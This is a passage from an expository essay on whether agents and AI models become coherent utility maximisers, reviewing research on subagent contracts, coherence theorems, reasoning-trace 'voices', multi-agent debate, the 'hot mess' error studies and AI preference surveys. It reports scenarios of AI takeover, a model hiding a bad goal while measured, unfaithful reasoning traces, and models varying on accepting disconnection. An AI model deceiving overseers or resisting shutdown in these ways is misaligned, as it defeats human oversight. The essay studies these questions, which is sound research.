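Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another but cannot rank a third against either of them. When no such case remains, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. A committee that keeps making worthwhile contracts should therefore end up acting like an agent with one utility function.

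They present this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. Their subagents think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or evolution sets up the contract for them. The argument also assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely. In the example with +3 and −1, suppose each subagent thinks there is an 80% chance of being offered the trade that hurts it. Each then expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 from the contract, so neither will sign.

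Members may also hide what a trade is worth to them. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary bargaining method can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

Something also has to hold the members to their agreement. Once the first trade arrives, the second member is about to lose 1 and would do better to veto it. People can sign a contract that a court will enforce, but it is less clear what would bind the parts of a brain. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth remarks that none of this will get the pancreas and the thalamus to trade energy with each other at special prices. Soares concedes that many real systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

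If the two members agree to accept both trades, they end the deadlock, but they still disagree about each trade because one gains from it and the other loses. To remove the conflict, both would have to adopt the combined score as their own aim.

### Do the theorems prove that agents must be coherent?

Some AI researchers have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*. Such a strategy is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Since an advanced AI would avoid dominated strategies, they conclude that it would act as if it had a utility function. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and argues that none of them states the claim about dominated strategies.

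The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that an agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* The agent ranks any two options or considers them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
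- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem does not imply that an agent who breaks these conditions will lose anything. Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they apply to beliefs and leave preferences unrestricted. The complete class theorem links dominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

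In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four conditions. Thornley replies that these are arguments with debatable assumptions, not theorems. In Gustafsson's argument for completeness, someone who owns the egg swaps it for the album, then trades the album back for the egg and pays a dollar. This person cannot rank the options in either swap, so their preferences permit both, yet they end up a dollar poorer.

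But nothing in their preferences forces them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg would keep the album. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

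This policy prevents losses, but Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about missed gains. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes another policy, the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any plan if another available plan is at least as good according to all of its utility functions and better according to at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the remaining plans.

For the committee in the table, the rule excludes refusing both trades, because accepting both is better for each member. It still permits accepting only the first trade, which gives an average of (+1.5, −0.5), or accepting only the second. The agent can therefore rule out refusing both trades without deciding how much weight each member deserves.

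Wentworth objected that agents often don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that an agent can plan with probabilities, and that if it has no idea it is missing a gain, it has no reason to change its preferences.

This seems logically right, but the practical difference may be small. Suppose the committee faces the same situation twice and follows the Caprice Rule each time. It happens to accept only the first trade on one occasion and only the second on the other. Its average total is (+1, +1). If it had accepted either trade on both occasions, its total would have been (+2, +2). The rule would have excluded this wasteful pair of choices if the committee had planned both occasions together. In general, if an agent can randomise, any single plan that is not dominated maximises some weighted sum of its utility functions. So the more of its life an agent plans as a whole,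 the more it will act as if it had fixed weights, even if it first picked those weights arbitrarily.

Thornley hopes that designers could use incomplete preferences to build an AI that has no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, and so would have no reason to resist. He acknowledges that such an agent might not mind filling the gaps in its preferences, and could then stop being safe to shut down.

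### A push towards coherence

Incoherence may disadvantage agents enough that they reduce it, even if no theorem proves that they must be coherent. Katja Grace (2021) defends this weaker claim against an argument by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground could be maximising a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is not the victim of a money pump, because they wanted to visit Paris. Coherence may therefore seem useless for predicting what an agent will do.

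Grace answers that it depends on the agent's preferences. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second couple have a reason to change something and will probably drive off sooner or later. They are like Wentworth's committee, and agreeing to toss a coin would be one way to merge.

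Grace also describes an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then saves $1 by restricting the owner to evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. If the program wants to save the owner money, it has a reason to correct its preferences. If it doesn't, its makers may correct them, or customers may choose a better program.

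She expects an agent that corrects itself this way to keep roughly the values it had. If it was willing to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it might settle on twelve. This would support the view that conflict is a passing stage, but only for conflict that wastes something the agent wants. The bread shopper has no such reason to change, because choosing between size and price wastes nothing.

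Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and other pressures may oppose it, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. The pressure is probably strongest where mistakes are expensive and rivals are quick to exploit them, as in financial trading, and weak where people choose between hypothetical spouses.

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod doubts that the process would end in a single utility function. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) defines strong coherence, roughly, as always choosing the action with the highest expected value according to one fixed utility function. DragonGod argues that no animal is like this and that learning is unlikely to produce such an agent. Natural selection favoured whatever helped mammals to reproduce, but it gave them fear, play, friendship and love, which they value for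 their own sake. DragonGod sees values as influences that past success has strengthened and different situations bring out. The post is described by its author as low-confidence speculation.

Mammals are good evidence that selecting agents by one score does not necessarily produce agents that pursue that score. They are weaker evidence against utility functions, because someone could value play, friendship and love for their own sake and still trade them off at steady rates.

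One reader replied that an agent's different influences could learn not to interfere with one another, and that the agent could resolve the conflicts it cared about without becoming a utility maximiser overall. Another pointed out that agents with changeable values could still build utility-maximising machines. DragonGod wanted experiments on whether AI systems become more coherent as they grow, and researchers have since begun to measure the preferences of AI models directly.

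In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency*, Richard Ngo (2025) considers how subagents might cooperate without merging completely. He is looking for one theory that covers agents at every scale, from the parts of a mind to organisations of people, and calls his proposal coalitional agency. He thinks combining subagents into a single utility maximiser is too inflexible. He would rather they made decisions through procedures that give them no reason to lie about what they want, and considers markets, auctions and voting as possible models.

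Parts with separate aims have a reason to exaggerate, as in Brocas and Carrillo's model of the brain. Suppose a committee adds up the utilities its members report, and a trade would give one member +1 and the other −2. The total is −1, so the committee should refuse. But if the first member claims the trade is worth +10, the committee will accept it. The committee therefore cannot trust the reported utilities it needs to merge into a single agent.

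Ngo's theory is unfinished, and he does not prove that a coalition can do as well as a single maximiser. Lying is also a problem only if the members can keep secrets from one another. If the subagents were parts of a program and could inspect one another's utility functions, exaggeration would not work, and they would have less reason to stay separate.

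## Arguments between voices inside reasoning models

Some AI language models already write something like a discussion among several people before they answer a question. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. As the model attempts many problems during training, the kinds of writing that lead to correct answers become more likely. Traces often contain phrases such as "wait" and "no, actually", as if someone had interrupted.

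Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these interruptions help explain why reasoning models do well. They think the models improve their reasoning by simulating a conversation between perspectives that question and correct one another. They mention Minsky's society of mind as a forerunner.

They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without this training. The most informative comparisons are between models that share a base model, as DeepSeek-R1 does with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B does with Qwen-2.5-32B. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each trace. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that showed a behaviour more than once, after adjusting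 for the problem and the length of the trace.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Conflict matters most for Minsky's view, and in the DeepSeek pair the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

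The judge also divided each trace among the perspectives it found and gave each one a personality. In a chemistry problem it found five, including a disagreeable "critical verifier". The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It matched 82% of the text to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how the judge handles one person's words. Its instructions listed "wait", "let me check" and a move from calculation to error correction as possible signs of a new perspective, so it could count one person checking their own arithmetic as two people.

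### A first answer overturned

Here is a short invented example of a trace. The question is how long a lift takes to go from floor 1 to floor 8 if it takes 12 seconds to go from floor 1 to floor 4 at the same steady speed.

> Floor 8 is twice as high as floor 4, so the lift needs twice as long, which is 24 seconds. Wait, that can't be right. The lift starts on floor 1, so it climbs only three storeys to reach floor 4. That's 4 seconds a storey. Floor 8 is seven storeys up, so the lift needs 7 × 4 = 28 seconds.

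The judge would probably count a conflict here, and might find two characters, one hasty and one careful. The two answers can't both be right, so this is internal conflict in the broad sense. But the trace contains no further argument for 24 once the mistake is visible. Newell's lone explorer would also give up a path at a dead end, while Minsky's Wrecker would keep pursuing its goal.

The way reasoning models are trained is another reason to doubt that their voices are rivals. The modules of the Princeton agent had separate aims because each learned from its own reward. A reasoning model trained on correct answers gets one reward for the whole trace, so its hasty and careful parts are rewarded together. If its voices are subagents, they are more like the edge-finders in Minsky's robot, which all served one task.

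It matters less that a single network writes all the voices, since one novelist can write characters who want opposite things. A network might likewise represent several characters internally. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Language models learn from human writing, much of it by people arguing, so the conflict in a reasoning trace could be imitation. Kim and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, but none for conversation.

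Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Conflict between perspectives became more frequent, as did questions and answers. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation hardly increased, which suggests the model usually dropped one approach for another instead of combining them.

This is the paper's best evidence that conflict is useful. The model must have picked up the phrases from human text, but imitation doesn't explain why they became more common when training rewarded only the answer and its format. Still, a phrase can become more common just because it accompanies something useful. A model that tries more combinations of numbers will solve more puzzles, and it may write "no luck" after each failure. Training that encourages the extra attempts will then encourage the phrase too.

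In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to imitate correct solutions to the same 600 problems, written either as dialogues between characters or as monologues. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model that had imitated dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, against 28% for the one that had imitated monologues. With a similar model, Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy after 150 steps was 40% and 18%, respectively. However, the sample dialogue in the paper tries a wrong approach and then abandons it, while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it. The dialogues may have taught the models how to recover from a mistake, which a monologue could also teach.

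In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models on crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles. They looked for places where a trace abandons one strategy for another, which is a stricter test than looking for the word "wait". These changes of strategy appeared in about 6.3% of more than a million traces, and the researchers did not find that training made them more common. In mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of traces with such a change and 33% of traces without one. That doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because a model is more likely to change when its first attempt is going badly. When the researchers prompted the same model to reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and it corrected about twice as many answers as it spoiled.

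### Adding surprise

Kim and colleagues also tried to cause conversation directly by altering a model's internal activity. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of recurring patterns called features. One of these, feature 30939, is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation in conversation. Strengthening it raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, a larger gain than strengthening randomly chosen features produced, and made all four conversational behaviours more frequent. Steering the model in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

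However, the accuracy figures do not control for the length of the traces. In the paper's example, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the added surprise, it writes one short paragraph and uses numbers it was not given, such as 2.5. With it, the model tries one combination after another until it notices that 46 + 54 is 100 and 52 − 77 is −25. It has searched for longer and checked its sums, but no voice has defended an answer that another rejected. To test whether the improvement comes from argument or from a longer search, the researchers could let the unaltered model keep trying until it had written as much.

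They did control for length when they looked inside the network. The added surprise activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, which could be a sign that several characters were active. But they had classified 20,891 of the 32,768 features, nearly two thirds, as related to personality or expertise, so an increase in almost any kind of varied activity would have looked much the same.

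Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, did roughly the opposite by preventing models from writing words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "however". QwQ-32B, one of the two reasoning models in Kim and colleagues' comparison, then wrote traces that were 16% to 31% shorter on three sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose by about 4 points on one set, rose by 1 on another and fell by 2 on the third. Models that reason about pictures lost more accuracy, about 7 points in the worst case. The models still checked their work without the forbidden words. This suggests that models can reason about mathematics without most of the conversational wording, though they may still need to check their work.

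### Does the argument produce the answer?

A trace may also be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably C. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. According to research summarised in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), reasoning models mention such hints only a minority of the time. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares traces to people thinking out loud, which often gives some insight into their reasoning but not always.

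A model that wrote the trace about the lift might therefore have worked out 28 before it wrote 24, in which case the written dispute didn't affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that test for this by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changes. If the model still answered 28 with everything after "24 seconds" deleted, it didn't need the written correction. Results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

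Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often a reasoning trace overturns its own answer. They studied eight reasoning models, including the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Kim and colleagues used, and marked each place where a trace reached a possible final answer. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and generally fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

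The trace about the lift is therefore unusual. But Kang and colleagues did not count disputes before the first complete answer, and much of the conflict that Kim and colleagues found may have occurred then. For example, a model can question and correct its second step, and so get its first complete answer right.

### Debates between separate models

A single trace with more disagreement is usually longer too, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement or the extra writing helps. Researchers can separate the two by using several models. In a *multi-agent debate*, each model answers a question alone, then reads the other answers and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the models vote. For comparison, researchers can take a majority vote among models that never see each other's work.

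Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven tests. One copy alone averaged 72.1%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. A vote on the five copies' first answers, without debate, averaged 76.9%.

They also gave a mathematical reason. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each debater starts with 6 units of belief in the right one and 4 in the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers and adds one unit of belief to whichever option each one supports. On average three of the five are right, so its beliefs become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. A single round can raise or lower its confidence in the right answer, but the expected value never changes. By contrast, a majority vote on five independent answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, is right 68% of the time.

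The proof assumes that debaters cannot tell good answers from bad. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate can help if confident answers count for more and confident debaters are more often right. If the three right answers in the example counted double, the debater's beliefs would become 12 and 6, or 67%. But a vote could use the same weights. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theory with different assumptions, in which debate can do better than the initial vote.

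*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) controlled more carefully for the amount of computation in its tests of 23 fairly small models. It compared each debate with a vote on nine independent answers, because three debaters answering in three rounds produce nine answers.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
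| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer, but the vote among independent answers did as well or better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote, because the models had to read one another's answers. Disagreement corrected more answers than it spoiled, mostly in the first exchange, but additional independent answers were at least as good a use of the same effort.

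Even when teams combined different models, debate scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models. Giving the debaters distinct personalities also lowered accuracy. This seems to count against the idea that a mixture of personalities makes reasoning models accurate, but the mixture itself was not the cause, since three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy even more. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the best ones leave little room for improvement on these tests, so stronger models might gain more from debating harder questions.

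Other comparisons mostly had similar results. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their own answers without seeing any others improved as much as models that debated. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that adding debaters improved the results, but adding rounds of debate made them worse. *RedDebate* (2025), which tested whether models give safe responses, is an exception. There, debate reduced errors more than self-criticism did, even when both used the same number of tokens.

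Ferreira and colleagues note that debate has had its clearest successes when some participants have information that others lack, as vision and touch did in Minsky's robot. The voices in a trace, however, all work from the same question and the same network. A change of approach might still help by giving the model a cue that brings up something it learned in training but had not yet used, much as Beatrice Ogden's name reminded Jack where she lives.

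## Whether AI models become more coherent as they grow more capable

A model that argues with itself while it reasons may still pursue a single goal. In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala responded to an argument from a Facebook discussion that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, will be too divided by conflict among its parts to pursue a unified goal. If the argument is right, people have less reason to fear that one powerful AI will take over the world to fill it with something like paperclips.

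Sotala agreed that the problem is real. A mind has to decide how much priority to give each of its parts in each situation, and Sotala doubted that anyone could calculate the right priorities in advance, because they depend on the environment. For example, an obsession can lead to a career if it is with something that pays, such as programming, but can otherwise get in the way of one. Evolution is still adjusting these priorities by trial and error, and many people in each generation end up with bad ones.

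Bad priorities among an AI's parts may also be hard to correct from inside. Suppose one part designs microscopic machines and keeps refining the theory long after the AI needs it. If the other parts can't change the priorities, this part stays in control. If they can, each has a reason to seize control of the priorities and keep itself in charge. Minsky faced a similar choice when he asked why Work can't switch off Sleep.

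On the other side, Sotala pointed out that people and organisations largely act as if they had unified goals, even if they also act against them. Some people are more unified than others. Sotala thinks trauma divides people, while therapy and some kinds of meditation unify them, so the designer of a mind could build in something with the same unifying effect. Much human inconsistency comes from hiding traits that other people punish. An AI trained for a single goal might have no reason to hide traits, but one trained to give everybody an acceptable answer might have nearly as much reason as people do.

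Sotala concluded that the first superintelligent AI would probably be too divided to take over the world, but took little comfort from this because an AI could become far more unified than any person. If enough developers keep trying, one will eventually build such an AI.

The original argument has no threshold for how much division is too much, and a divided system can still achieve difficult things. The US government, for example, put people on the Moon despite having rival departments. The more modest claim that systems tend to become more divided as they become more capable is harder to dismiss, and researchers have tried to test it.

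### Fourteen people rank sixty entities

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Acting only to maximise one score is a very strict constraint, and he expected it to be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

He tested the idea by asking fourteen people with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning for their opinions. Four of them listed sixty AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked all sixty by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person did two of these jobs, but nobody knew the hypothesis or ranked the entries on both qualities. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

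The people ranking intelligence largely agreed with one another, but those ranking coherence often did not. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that it could mislead because people understand fewer of a crow's reasons than a sea anemone's, so the crow may look less coherent even if it is just as coherent.

The question may also have mixed up three different things: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first because it does only one thing, while a person with many interests does badly on it even if none of those interests interferes with another. Only the third is about internal conflict, such as repeatedly making and breaking the same resolution.

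A less coherent agent can also be more effective than a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring an agent's effectiveness by multiplying its ability by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of ability that applies 80% of them to its goal applies 8 units, while an agent with 100 units that applies only 30% of them applies 30. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of his essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that its reassuring conclusion seems to depend on the assumption that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. The example shows why that assumption is doubtful.

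### The same mistake or a different one

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced opinions with measurements. The team worked in a research programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their error into two parts. *Bias* is the part of the error that stays the same on every attempt, and *variance* is the part that changes. For numerical answers, the average squared error is

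error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model makes four attempts:

| Answers | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column *error-incoherence*. They reasoned that an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal would fail the same way every time, so its errors would be mostly bias. If an AI's errors are mostly variance, its failures will look more like industrial accidents.

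The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The models answered general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about themselves, such as how they felt about being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question and adapted the formula to each kind of answer.

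The clearest result was that the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though the two halves were about equally accurate. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence.

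The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The older Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, while Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

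In another experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If a model's bias² is 1 and its variance is 4, variance makes up 80% of its error. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and its share of the error to 50%. Experiments with o4-mini confirmed this pattern. This suggests that a system can become more coherent by checking itself against independent attempts, though that is harder when an attempt changes the world irreversibly.

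### A disputed headline

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM (2026) objected that the word "incoherence" misleads readers. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is a confused one, but a model can have high error-incoherence while making hardly any errors. For example, if a small model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 2, the larger model has less than a third of the error and half the variance. Yet its error-incoherence is 67%, compared with 40% for the small model.

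In the bug-fixing task, a model can score as more incoherent because it has become better at the task. For any single test, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, equals the pass rate, which is also the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if the model tried again. If a model's code passes a test on 10% of attempts, variance accounts for 10% of its error on that test. If the model improves until it passes 90% of the time, variance accounts for 90%.

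RobertM also argued that the paper's abstract gave too much weight to cases where larger models were more incoherent, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. For example, larger Gemma 3 models had lower error-incoherence in four of the five groups of questions.

In the discussion beneath RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors apologised for sloppy parts of an accompanying blog post but defended the paper. The paper's main comparison of size and coherence included the survey, the small networks and the Qwen3 models. More capable systems were more incoherent in the survey and the small networks, while the result for the Qwen3 models depended on difficulty. The author concluded that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. That is a fair summary, though the survey measured people's impressions and the small networks did only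 one artificial task. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and the effect of length their most robust finding.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that even the effect of length may come from the questions. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one could make a plausible case for any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was reasoning. The correlation would still be real, but it would be little evidence of how models work.

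RobertM also pointed out that a model hiding a bad goal could behave well while anyone was measuring it. The author replied that a deceptive model would produce a consistent bad outcome, which counts as bias. That holds if an experiment catches the bad outcome, but splitting errors into bias and variance can't reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet.

### Does variance show conflict?

A more basic problem is that an agent's choices can vary without any internal conflict. If Ruth's chance of finishing her report is exactly 80%, she could toss a coin every evening to decide between work and sleep. Her choices would vary, but no part of her would object to any of them. As a commenter on RobertM's post observed, the best strategy in some games is to be unpredictable. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors, for example, chooses each move at random.

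An agent can also be in conflict without varying, as a stickleback would be if it always stopped at the boundary to dig.

The small networks are the best evidence that variance doesn't require rival goals. The researchers trained each one for a single task and ran it without randomness. The variance came from differences between starting points, as small errors built up over hundreds of steps. A network could therefore fail to carry out its aim reliably without having a competing aim.

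Sonnet 4's answers about being disconnected are harder to interpret. In one example, which the researchers chose for its high variance, the model switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. It might have had competing tendencies to accept and to resist disconnection, with the stronger one varying by chance, or it might have had no settled view and picked an answer arbitrarily. Either would produce the same variance. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the broader point that a single measure of incoherence combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

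Looking inside a single attempt would be a better test of whether an agent is in conflict with itself. Such an agent might write a piece of code, delete it, and write it again as different tendencies gained control. A member of Hägele's team acknowledged that the team had not studied whether a model's errors within one attempt fit together, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

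Variance between attempts matters when many copies of a model work together. If each copy picks a different approach to the same program, their code may not fit together, and the group has a conflict even if no single copy does. An agent that forgets its plans every day can conflict with its own earlier work in the same way. So variance may be a better measure of conflict within a group of agents, or within one agent over a long time, than within a mind at a single moment.

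### One score for five hundred outcomes

Larger models look much more unified when researchers ask them what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models from 2023 and 2024 which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They generally asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

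They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Since models sometimes change their answers, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard formula for turning such a number into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of ½, the formula gives Φ(1), and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

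The more capable the model, the better this method predicted choices the researchers had held back. Circular preferences also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

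This supports the view that conflict is a passing stage, at least for preferences. The theorems about coherent preferences do not guarantee such a trend, but it appeared in models that nobody had deliberately trained to have a utility function. Estimates of a model's utilities from its internal activity also improved as models grew.

However, a good fit doesn't rule out rival parts within a model. The choices of the committee in Wentworth and Lorell's argument would fit a utility function once its members had agreed on a contract, even though they still wanted different pizzas. The method also treats any inconsistency in a model's choices as random variation around one score, whatever its cause.

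One of the paper's results suggests that a model can contradict itself and still have an orderly ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. A single utility function can summarise the model's choices but cannot also account for its denial. The choices and the denial may come from different fragments that different questions bring into use, like David Lewis's beliefs about Princeton.

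### When the order changes the answer

Critics of such surveys object that a model's answers can depend on how the researcher asks the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and a smaller version. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and inserted the questions into long records of software work.

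The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to pick one. They therefore averaged the answers across both orders, which turned such cases into an even split, and the utility functions then fitted the choices much better.

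This is a reasonable explanation, but the example doesn't show that GPT-4o considered the two options equally good. If it did, raising the $3,000 by $100 should be enough to make it choose the money. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, its preferences would be incomplete, like those of the person who can't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Averaging the orders makes both cases look like a tie, and the published example can't distinguish them because it jumps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000.

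Forcing a choice can also create preferences that a model would not otherwise express. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked for their preferences directly, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Some of the completeness in a forced ranking therefore comes from requiring a choice, though "it depends" is often a sensible answer and isn't a sign of conflict.

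### A little more of a good thing

A stricter test is to change one option slightly and see whether the preference changes in the right direction. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this in *Incoherent Values* with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, by changing only the feature that made it attractive. For instance, a treatment might relieve a patient's pain for an hour, a day, a month and so on. They kept 100 of these sets after checks that included asking another model, GPT-5.5, to rank the seven versions.

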